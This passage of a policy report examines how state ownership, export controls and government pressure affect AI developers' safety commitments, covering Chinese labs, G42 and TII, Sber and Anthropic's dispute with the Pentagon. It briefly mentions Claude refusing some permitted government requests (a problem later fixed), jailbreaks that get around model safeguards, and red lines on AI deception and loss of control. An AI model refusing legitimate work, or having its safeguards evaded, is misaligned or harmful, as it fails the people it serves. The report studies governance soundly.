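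The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Analysts disagree about how much it will restrict open models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, asked in a headline whether the door was closing on open weights, while Concordia AI's headline described the controls as "not the end of open weight". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) had argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The 2023 regulation commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", which could support either openness or control.

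### State money and state pressure

A private company can be subject to several kinds of influence at once. Zhipu, for example, has local-government investors and, since listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, public shareholders, who seem to like open releases. Chang reports in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that the share price rose by almost a third on the day Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and promised to make it open source. An American order suspending leading US models overseas came at about the same time and may have caused part of the rise.

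State investors do not necessarily make a company more cautious, since a local fund that wants jobs and a high share price may have no interest in stopping a release. The state also does not need a minority stake to put pressure on a company, because ministries can speak to it directly. According to CNAS, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the commerce ministry had convened Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, all private companies, to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release.

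The companies may also have had some influence. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators against tighter controls. The October draft was much milder than a ban on public release, though the ministry may never have favoured the strictest option.

There is more public evidence that DeepSeek has access to senior officials than that it takes orders from them. In January 2025, Premier Li Qiang invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. The invitation gave the company a chance to be heard and probably made it harder to refuse a later request, but it does not show that officials direct DeepSeek's safety decisions. Suspicions of closer ties are common abroad, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu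 have denied American allegations of links to the Chinese military.

### Passivity or respect for the law?

Chinese developers tend to treat safety as a legal obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own, according to the Asia Society. The July 2026 AI Safety Index criticized this attitude as "complete passivity".

The opposite view is that laws constrain companies more than promises do. Several American companies weakened their promises to pause when competition increased, but Chinese companies cannot change the filing rules for that reason. Researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba have endorsed China's regulatory framework, according to a November 2025 news report listed by Concordia AI.

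Each argument is right about a different kind of risk. Chinese law gives officials the power to stop a service over political content, so a voluntary pledge would add little there. The rules are much vaguer for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A company that only follows the law may do very little about such risks until officials tell it to.

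Officials could still tell a company to hold back a model, even without the explicit power that Zhou Hui wants. The July talks suggest that a ministry can press a company to do so before any law requires it. Such pressure could prevent a disaster, but officials could also use it to keep a strong model away from foreign rivals or to rush a risky one into use at home. The company and the public cannot know in advance how officials will use it.

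### Three cases of restraint

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Zhipu planned to use the time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The delay fits both the promise to take appropriate safety measures when releasing open models and what Zhipu promised in Seoul. But it came about a month after news that the commerce ministry had talked to Zhipu about limiting such releases, so the company may have wanted to show officials that it could be trusted. Two weeks is also a small sacrifice. Once the weights are public, users can modify the model and remove many of its safeguards, so the delay would mainly give defenders a little time to prepare.

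Another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, made a larger change although it is not among the 22 signatories. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training while keeping the model's general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

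Moonshot's announcement came eight days after the draft export controls. The company must have made its decisions about training data earlier, so the draft probably did not cause them, although Moonshot may have known what officials were considering. Moonshot, which had not signed the pledge, gave up some of its model's abilities, while a signatory postponed a release by two weeks. These cases suggest that something other than the AIIA commitments, such as fear of misuse or regulation, is making Chinese developers more careful about hacking, but two cases cannot show that signing makes no difference.

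The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has gone further in writing than most private companies. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with red lines and early-warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception and several forms of loss of control. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 leading Chinese and foreign models against these red lines and warning signs. AI Frontiers called this a significant step forward for risk testing in China. State backing evidently did not prevent the laboratory from writing down limits that the AIIA commitments leave out.

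Concordia AI co-wrote that framework, so its favourable accounts of the laboratory's work come from a partner. The framework is also a guideline for developers in general. A research institute has less to lose from a delayed release than a company that depends on sales, and there is no public case of the laboratory withholding a valuable model because it had crossed a red line.

The laboratory may have more effect through national standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen. One of the vice-chairs, Wei Kai, comes from CAICT, so people who work on the voluntary commitments and on the Shanghai red lines now help write standards together. At the group's first meeting Zhou called for anticipating extreme risks. The priorities TC260 published a few days later included agents, safety guardrails and the grading of AI applications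 by risk, but no red line at which a developer would have to stop.

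## What holds state-owned AI developers outside China to their word?

The two Emirati signatories of the Seoul commitments answer to the same ruling family, but only G42 is known to have done what it promised. It published a safety framework on time, in February 2025, while TII had not published one by that December. G42 needs American chips and partners, which gives it a reason to look trustworthy that TII may not have. This explains much of what G42 has done to keep American technology away from China, but it explains less about G42's promises on its own models, because the US government's published conditions barely address them.

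### Four developers and their owners

| Developer | Owner | Leaders | Models | Safety pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII, Abu Dhabi | Abu Dhabi's government, through the Advanced Technology Research Council | Faisal Al Bannai, the council's secretary-general | Falcon | Seoul commitments |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | The state fund Mubadala, Microsoft, the American investor Silver Lake and others | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman; Peng Xiao, chief executive | Jais | Seoul commitments |
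| Humain, Riyadh | Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chairman; Tareq Amin, chief executive | ALLaM | Did not sign in Seoul |
| Sber, Moscow | The Russian state, with 50% plus one share | Herman Gref, chief executive | GigaChat, Kandinsky | Russia's AI ethics code |

G42 is the hardest to classify. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* lists its shareholders, relying on Bloomberg, but does not give the size of each stake. On that evidence, G42 is state-linked. However, its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and Microsoft calls it "the UAE's sovereign AI company", so the government hardly needs a majority of the shares to control it.

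TII's recent models are small. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion parameters, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). Falcon Perception, an image-interpreting model announced in May, has 600 million (TII, 2026). Size does not explain why G42 published a framework and TII did not. TII could argue that models this small don't need a plan for catastrophic risks, but G42's Jais, a family of Arabic language models, is not at the frontier either.

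The Saudi crown prince launched Humain in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit. Sber is Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers.

### What G42 promised and TII did not

G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* sets thresholds for the dangers that a model could help someone develop a biological weapon and that it could automate cyberattacks. The company's online summary describes autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions. But G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists "autonomous decision-making risks" among the dangers that already have thresholds.

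As a model becomes more dangerous, G42 is supposed to strengthen its safeguards on two four-level scales. On the deployment scale, level 1 requires basic protections, level 2 adds live monitoring and filtering of users' requests, and level 3 adds a gradual release with attacks by testers. On the security scale, which covers theft, G42 might release a level 1 model openly, but it would encrypt a level 3 model and require more than one person to approve access. The summary describes level 4 on both scales only as the maximum. G42's full framework is one of the six in which METR found conditions for halting both development and deployment.

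TII's nearest public document is its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for the Falcon 3 models. Its four rules forbid users from breaking the law, harming minors or other living beings, spreading harmful falsehoods or harassing people. The rules place no limit on TII itself, and someone who has downloaded an open model can ignore them without TII finding out.

Ray O Johnson, TII's chief executive according to Computer Weekly, described Abu Dhabi's AI research as "safe, transparent and sovereign by design". TII may well have internal tests to support this, but outsiders have no threshold to hold it to.

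### Who could stop a model at G42

Four bodies inside G42 share decisions about its AI. An executive council approves policies and reports to the company's board. A frontier committee must approve high-risk uses and frontier models, and a review committee assesses AI products more generally and can halt a project "in extreme cases". A responsible-AI team hears from both committees and gives final sign-off.

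G42 calls the review committee independent, meaning that it is separate from the teams whose work it reviews, but the committee is not independent of the company. The executive council gets its authority from the chief executive, and the governance board that G42 (2025) announced with the framework consisted of G42's own staff. The chief executive answers to a board chaired by the national security adviser. If the government wanted a model that the frontier committee had rejected, the dispute would quickly reach the adviser, who represents the government.

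G42 can also grant temporary exceptions to its responsible-AI policy, but managers must ask for approval before departing from it. This is normal corporate practice. But since the safety framework is one of the measures that put the policy into effect, G42 could perhaps use an exception to carry out a government order without breaking its own procedures. Outsiders would not know unless the company published the exception.

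The main outside check on G42 is an annual external audit of its governance. In October 2025, eight months after publishing its safety framework, G42 still described these audits as planned. Its executive council had terms of reference by then but was only "ready to actively engage". G42 also has an anonymous hotline run by another company, and it intends to update its transparency report every year. Until an auditor's findings are public, most of the evidence that G42 follows its framework comes from the company itself.

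Weak internal oversight is common in AI companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues ranked G42's framework third of twelve. They found that seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and that the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. G42 scored 25% on the risk officer criterion because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail.

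### The agreement with Microsoft

G42 began to distance itself from China before it signed safety commitments in Seoul. In December 2023 it said it would phase out purchases from the Chinese technology company Huawei, which had supplied its data centres and was under American sanctions. Fortune (2023) quoted Xiao as saying that if American partners shared data with G42, "we are accountable" for keeping it safe. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, 2024).

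The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft (2024) described it as an agreement between the two companies, which they drew up "in close consultation with both the UAE and U.S. governments". It seems to work roughly as follows:

1. The two governments influence the terms and receive assurances about how the companies will behave.
2. G42 and Microsoft make binding promises to each other on security, trade rules and responsible AI.
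3. Microsoft checks how G42 uses the technology. TNW reports that Microsoft has audit rights.
4. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can presumably enforce the contract or withdraw, and Washington can refuse export licences.

The last step is an inference, because the public knows the agreement mainly by its headings. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, lists these as cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. "Responsible AI" could mean testing models for dangerous abilities, or little more than avoiding bias and labelling chatbots. The public descriptions do not specify which, and they include no penalties.

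Information about compliance comes mostly from people with a stake in the arrangement. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut its ties to China. He was defending his government's policy, but he probably had access to intelligence that outsiders lack.

The agreement might explain the safety framework. G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month after Microsoft invested. Microsoft signed them too, and both companies met the same deadline. G42 may have felt obliged to keep up with its new shareholder, or Microsoft may have shown it how to do such work. G42 also had expert help from SaferAI and METR in writing the framework. But there is no public evidence that Microsoft or either government required one.

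### Chips with an expiry date

G42's need for chips gives Washington more power over it than the Microsoft contract does. The US think tank CSIS found in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data-centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described a proposed deal that would let G42 buy computing power equivalent to 1 million to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Critics feared that some of the hardware would end up in China.

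G42's security measures were not enough at first to secure US export licences. In October 2025 the United States approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that G42 was still waiting for its licences, although it said it had "gold-standard" protections. In November the United States cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems and gave Humain a similar clearance. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

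By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system for its data centres. According to the UAE Embassy, the pilot version uses cryptography to track every task on the chips and lets American partners see in real time whether anyone unauthorised is using them. Helberg called this "a voluntary framework". No law obliged G42 to offer it, but the promise probably binds the company because it could hardly withdraw while it still needed the chips.

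The latest terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026), a Commerce Department rule from July. UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can too, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. The commerce secretary should decide on an application within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

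G42's executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report that TNW summarised in September. G42 declined to comment.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) further tightened the conditions for everyone. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that remotely supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power. Data-centre operators must investigate who owns or controls their customers.

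All these conditions concern who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are. The July rule does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold one back. G42 could weaken its safety framework and still qualify under the published terms. American officials can watch who uses G42's data centres and might spot an unusually large training run, but they would not learn from this whether the resulting model could help someone make a weapon.

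Washington also had other reasons to favour the UAE. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's help in a recent American military operation and Emirati investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee point to an Emirati investment in President Trump's cryptocurrency company that preceded several decisions benefiting the UAE. Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it would not otherwise have received. If access to chips depends mainly on investment and military help, G42 risks less by breaking a safety promise.

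### American suppliers that ask for less

TII also relies on an American company. It trained its Falcon models on Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and published its own safety framework. So having a careful American supplier is not enough to make a firm publish one. But renting computers is a much looser tie than the one between G42 and Microsoft. Amazon earns money from TII, and there is no sign that it has asked about TII's promises.

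The July rule may give TII better terms than G42. If TII counts as a government agency, it can receive advanced chips without a licence and without the expiry date that applies to G42. But the rule excludes state-owned corporations and anyone who only receives grants or contracts from an agency, so it is unclear whether TII qualifies. If it does, its closer state ownership has spared it the scrutiny that G42 must accept.

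Humain does not fit well with the idea that dependence on American chips leads developers to publish safety frameworks. It needs those chips as badly as G42 does, and in May 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025). Yet in December 2025 METR did not list Humain among the developers with published frameworks. Humain was only seven months old and had never promised to publish one, so this was not a breach. Its case suggests that a Gulf developer can get American chips without publishing anything about catastrophic risks.

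### Russia's AI ethics code

Russia's AI ethics code is a pledge that the state promoted at home and that no American partner polices. An industry alliance that includes Sber drafted it with the economy ministry and a government research centre. Sber, the internet company Yandex and other organisations signed the code in Moscow in October 2021, and several hundred more have joined since.

Signatories of the code agree to put people's interests first, avoid discrimination, assess risks and tell users when they are dealing with a machine. They can appoint an ethics officer, and a commission oversees how they apply the code. The code consists of recommendations and has no fines. It has no thresholds like those in the Seoul commitments and no promise to withhold a model that proves too dangerous.

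The Russian code covers only civilian AI, so Sber, which answers to the state, could supply a military system without breaking it. The code also puts the use of "strong" AI, meaning systems with broad, general abilities, under state control. The Seoul signatories said they would stop at a threshold, but the Russian signatories left that decision to the government. Like China's AIIA commitments, the code contains little for a government to override.

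Sber may have signed the code partly because of foreign pressure, so its signature doesn't clearly show what a state can achieve without that pressure. In 2021 the bank still had many foreign shareholders and could buy Western technology, and it may have wanted to impress its shareholders and suppliers. American export controls and sanctions cut most of those ties in 2022. Sber has kept promoting AI ethics since then, which shows that a state-owned firm may stay in an initiative after losing its foreign audience. But staying requires little of Sber. A case in which the code delayed a product that the Russian government wanted would be a better test, but none is publicly known.

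### Dependence or ownership?

Dependence on the United States explains G42's behaviour better than ownership does. G42 and TII are both close to Abu Dhabi's rulers and subject to the same national guidance, including the UAE government's *UAE's International Stance on Artificial Intelligence Policy*, whose principles include safety. Their government's general attitude to AI therefore cannot account for the difference between the two firms. G42's removal of Huawei equipment and the monitoring of data centres also make most sense as concessions to Washington.

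It is harder to explain why G42 published the framework. It may have wanted to reassure Americans in general, even if nobody demanded it. G42 also sells services abroad, has American shareholders and can afford specialist staff, whereas TII is a research institute that gives many of its models away. Any of these differences could have led G42 to publish, and a single comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

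Chance could also explain why G42 published a framework and TII did not. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories published one. If G42 and TII each had an independent 60% chance of publishing, the probability that only G42 would do so was 24% (0.6 × 0.4), so the outcome is weak evidence for any theory. Humain and Sber add little evidence, since neither made the promise that G42 kept.

Even if dependence is the right explanation, it protects only the promises that the foreign government cares about. In the earlier model of a firm's decision, the threat of losing chips raises F, the sanction for a breach, only if Washington notices the breach and objects. G42 would probably lose its chips if it sold computing power to a Chinese military laboratory, but it might keep them if it released a model that had crossed its own biological threshold, especially if Abu Dhabi and Washington both wanted the model.

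April 2027 may provide better evidence. If G42 secures lasting access to chips and still publishes its audits and updates its framework, its promise will look like more than a way to get chips. A sale to American owners would spoil the test, because G42's ownership and its dependence on Washington would change at the same time.

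## Do American AI developers keep their commitments when their own government objects?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have no state owner, and they can take their government to court. In 2026 that government put heavy pressure on Anthropic twice, in opposite directions. In February the Pentagon demanded that it lift its last limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep two models away from foreigners, and Anthropic obeyed. American developers have also given up several promises that no official is known to have ordered them to break.

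### The two limits and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for commercial ones. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the military policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

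Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so the Pentagon could have crossed either of these two limits without the company finding out. Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

Anthropic limited Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could be very grave. It limited Claude's use in surveillance because, it argued, AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. A contract allowing "any lawful use" would not have met its concern about surveillance, because some of the uses it feared were probably legal.

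Hegseth made that phrase a standard term in January 2026. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. His two threats, the supply-chain label and the Defense Production Act, are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

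On 26 February Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth barred all companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

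The formal supply-chain label followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, had written three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael called the company "hostile" and its risk "unacceptable". On 4 March he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

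Hegseth had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the label imposed under the second law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the military's need for AI during an active conflict.

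The final rulings also had opposite outcomes. This account of the second draws mainly on *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site that quotes the opinion at length.

| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress first passed for the 2011 defence budget | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
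| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | Largely because Anthropic had criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Should have come before the penalties | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Label, government-wide ban and order to contractors all unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

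Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review exclusions under the 2018 law, and that court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower power, section 3252. On Lin's reading, the government had to show a risk of something like covert sabotage, which does not describe a company that states its terms openly. Under the 2018 law, as the majority read it, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought it was enough to justify exclusion that Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude.

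Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic again, and defence contractors may use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's broader order to contractors. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy anything.

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, and the difference in statutes does not explain why. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and first raised one after the argument became public. She also noted the government's own claim in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the supposed danger. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic had campaigned for AI regulation for years, and that the government acted only when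 the company refused the contract term.

Lin's explanation better fits the haste and Michael's friendly email, while the majority's better fits the timing of the original threat, which Hegseth made before Amodei's public refusal and explicitly tied to the contract. Both motives may well have been present.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the San Francisco case could also continue for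 a long time.

### The case for letting the government decide

The government's main argument is about who should control the use of force. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that, when the risks compete, "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported. (The administration now calls the Pentagon the Department of War.)

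The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in that court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Relying on such a supplier is also a practical worry, because a commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know that it will work. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic later told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use, but an officer might reasonably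 not want to discuss such questions with a supplier during a battle.

Reuters quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Claude had already refused some requests from government users, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

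That last point applies to every supplier of advanced AI. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so the main difference was the government's distrust of the company. The company had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company trying to control military operations would be unlikely to do.

The democratic argument seems to be a strong reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to stop the Treasury, or a contractor's accounting department, from using Claude. An elected government can also be wrong about what should be lawful, or fail to update its laws. A supplier that declines to help does not prevent Congress from acting.

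Thayer's argument would be stronger if only one company made models good enough for the military, because its refusal could then amount to a veto. Hegseth had many other vendors, which weakens the claim that the company that refused had a veto, but also means that its refusal protected less.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. These sound like the two limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract over.

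OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes. It relied for protection mostly on existing law, the Pentagon's own policies and technical safeguards that OpenAI would run itself. A few days later, after criticism, it added more explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, which is a reason to give his opinion somewhat less weight.

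The two companies' terms differ most when a use is legal but dangerous. Anthropic's terms would allow it to forbid such a use. Whether OpenAI's terms allow the use depends much more on how the government interprets the law, although a technical safeguard might still block it. This difference is large if Anthropic is right that surveillance law has fallen behind.

OpenAI replaced Anthropic within a day, much faster than Talisman was replaced when it sold its Sudanese oil stake. The public argument may still have influenced OpenAI somewhat, because the company had to explain its terms to employees and customers who had been following the dispute. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

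The next supplier may find it harder to object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument in its petition, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### The June order to keep models from foreigners

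On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was switching off two of its advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. The government had ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not an American national, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic cut off Americans too, presumably because it could not quickly tell who was a foreigner.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards against misuse. The company considered these weaknesses minor and said that other companies' models had them too.

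The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) described the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely one. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but those letters named particular buyers, and no earlier order had covered every foreigner in the world.

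A Danish accountant's use of Claude has no obvious connection to weapons of mass destruction. The government could answer that anybody might pass on what a jailbroken model told them, but that would apply equally to Americans and to other companies' models. Just Security noted that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out after the Pentagon dispute. Lin's later finding of retaliation in February makes the suspicion more plausible, though it doesn't show what motivated the Commerce Department in June. A serious jailbreak of a powerful model would also have been a good reason to act quickly.

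Anthropic had judged these two models safe enough to release, as the Seoul commitments let it do. The government overruled that judgement, although it owned no shares in the firm. Until the government withdrew the order, it held Anthropic to more restraint than the firm had chosen, which is what AI safety advocates usually want.

The order was still a poor substitute for a pledge. A published threshold lets a developer see in advance what it must do, and lets outsiders check whether it complied. The order was secret, so Anthropic's competitors could not tell how weak a safeguard had to be before the government would act, or what repairs would be enough. It was also unclear whether the order reduced the danger much, since foreign customers could switch to other American models or to Chinese ones.

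Within four months, one department wanted fewer restrictions on Claude and another wanted more. These aims do not strictly conflict, because a government may want a powerful tool for its own army and also want to keep it from foreigners. But a developer's safety pledge is about how dangerous the technology is, not who has it. A company that simply did what its government wanted would have dropped its limits in February and withheld its models in June, regardless of its own view of the risk.

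### Pause pledges

In July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index criticised developers for weakening their pause promises, but no government is known to have demanded the change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, the same month it refused the Pentagon. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

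OpenAI and Google DeepMind had given similar reasons a year earlier. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, and would announce the decision. Google DeepMind wrote that its use of the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its February 2025 framework, Meta had promised to stop developing a model whose critical risks it could not reduce, but the reviewers counted Meta among the companies that had since retreated.

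The companies have a point. A pause does little good if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later, and the careful company may lose the influence it hoped to use. But each company can now cite the others as a reason not to pause. These exceptions apply when competition is intense and somebody is tempted to take a risk, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

None of this clearly breaks the Seoul commitments, which let a company change its promises if it does so publicly before it would otherwise break them. Companies can still be cautious under the rewritten promises, as OpenAI was when it paused the training of an internal model in November 2026, but outsiders now have less to hold them to.

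Anthropic gave up the pause pledge while it defended the two military limits. In the earlier model of a firm's decision, the limits had a low cost of compliance, c, because they ruled out only a small part of what the Pentagon might do with Claude, but the government's penalty, G, was large. Keeping the pause pledge carried no government penalty but could have lost the company its place among the leading developers. On this reading, competition was more effective than pressure from the defence secretary at weakening a commitment. Managers' convictions might also explain the difference, if they believed that pausing alone was useless but that helping with mass surveillance was wrong.

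The government may have contributed indirectly to these changes. The Trump administration had praised itself for removing constraints on AI developers, so a company that loosened its own rules had little reason to expect Washington to object. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI justified their changes by what other developers might do, and that reasoning makes sense without hidden government pressure.

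### Earlier reversals on military use

American companies had been relaxing their rules on military work for two years before Hegseth's ultimatum. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, making an exception to its usage policy. It presented this as a contribution to the security of the United States and its allies.

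Google's reversal is the most informative, because the company had once passed up military work partly to keep its promise. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the promise may not have been decisive.

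Google deleted the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on national security, among other things.

In these cases the government seems to have influenced companies mainly as a customer. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company that bans military work gives up such contracts, which raises c even if no official mentions the ban. The companies may also have sincerely changed their minds, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defence work more respectable in much of the technology industry.

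Employees put the most pressure on Google in 2018, but they did not stop the company from reversing its pledge seven years later. A pledge that depends on staff anger may weaken as angry employees leave or the industry gets used to the work.

### What it cost to refuse, sue and speak

Anthropic could refuse because the government did not choose its board or managers. A state owner could have told the board to delete the two limits from the usage policy without issuing a public ultimatum.

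Refusing cost Anthropic business, though it is hard to say how much. Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, a party to the case, estimated that if the full measures took effect it would lose between 50% and 100% of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin thought that her injunction explained why the damage had been limited.

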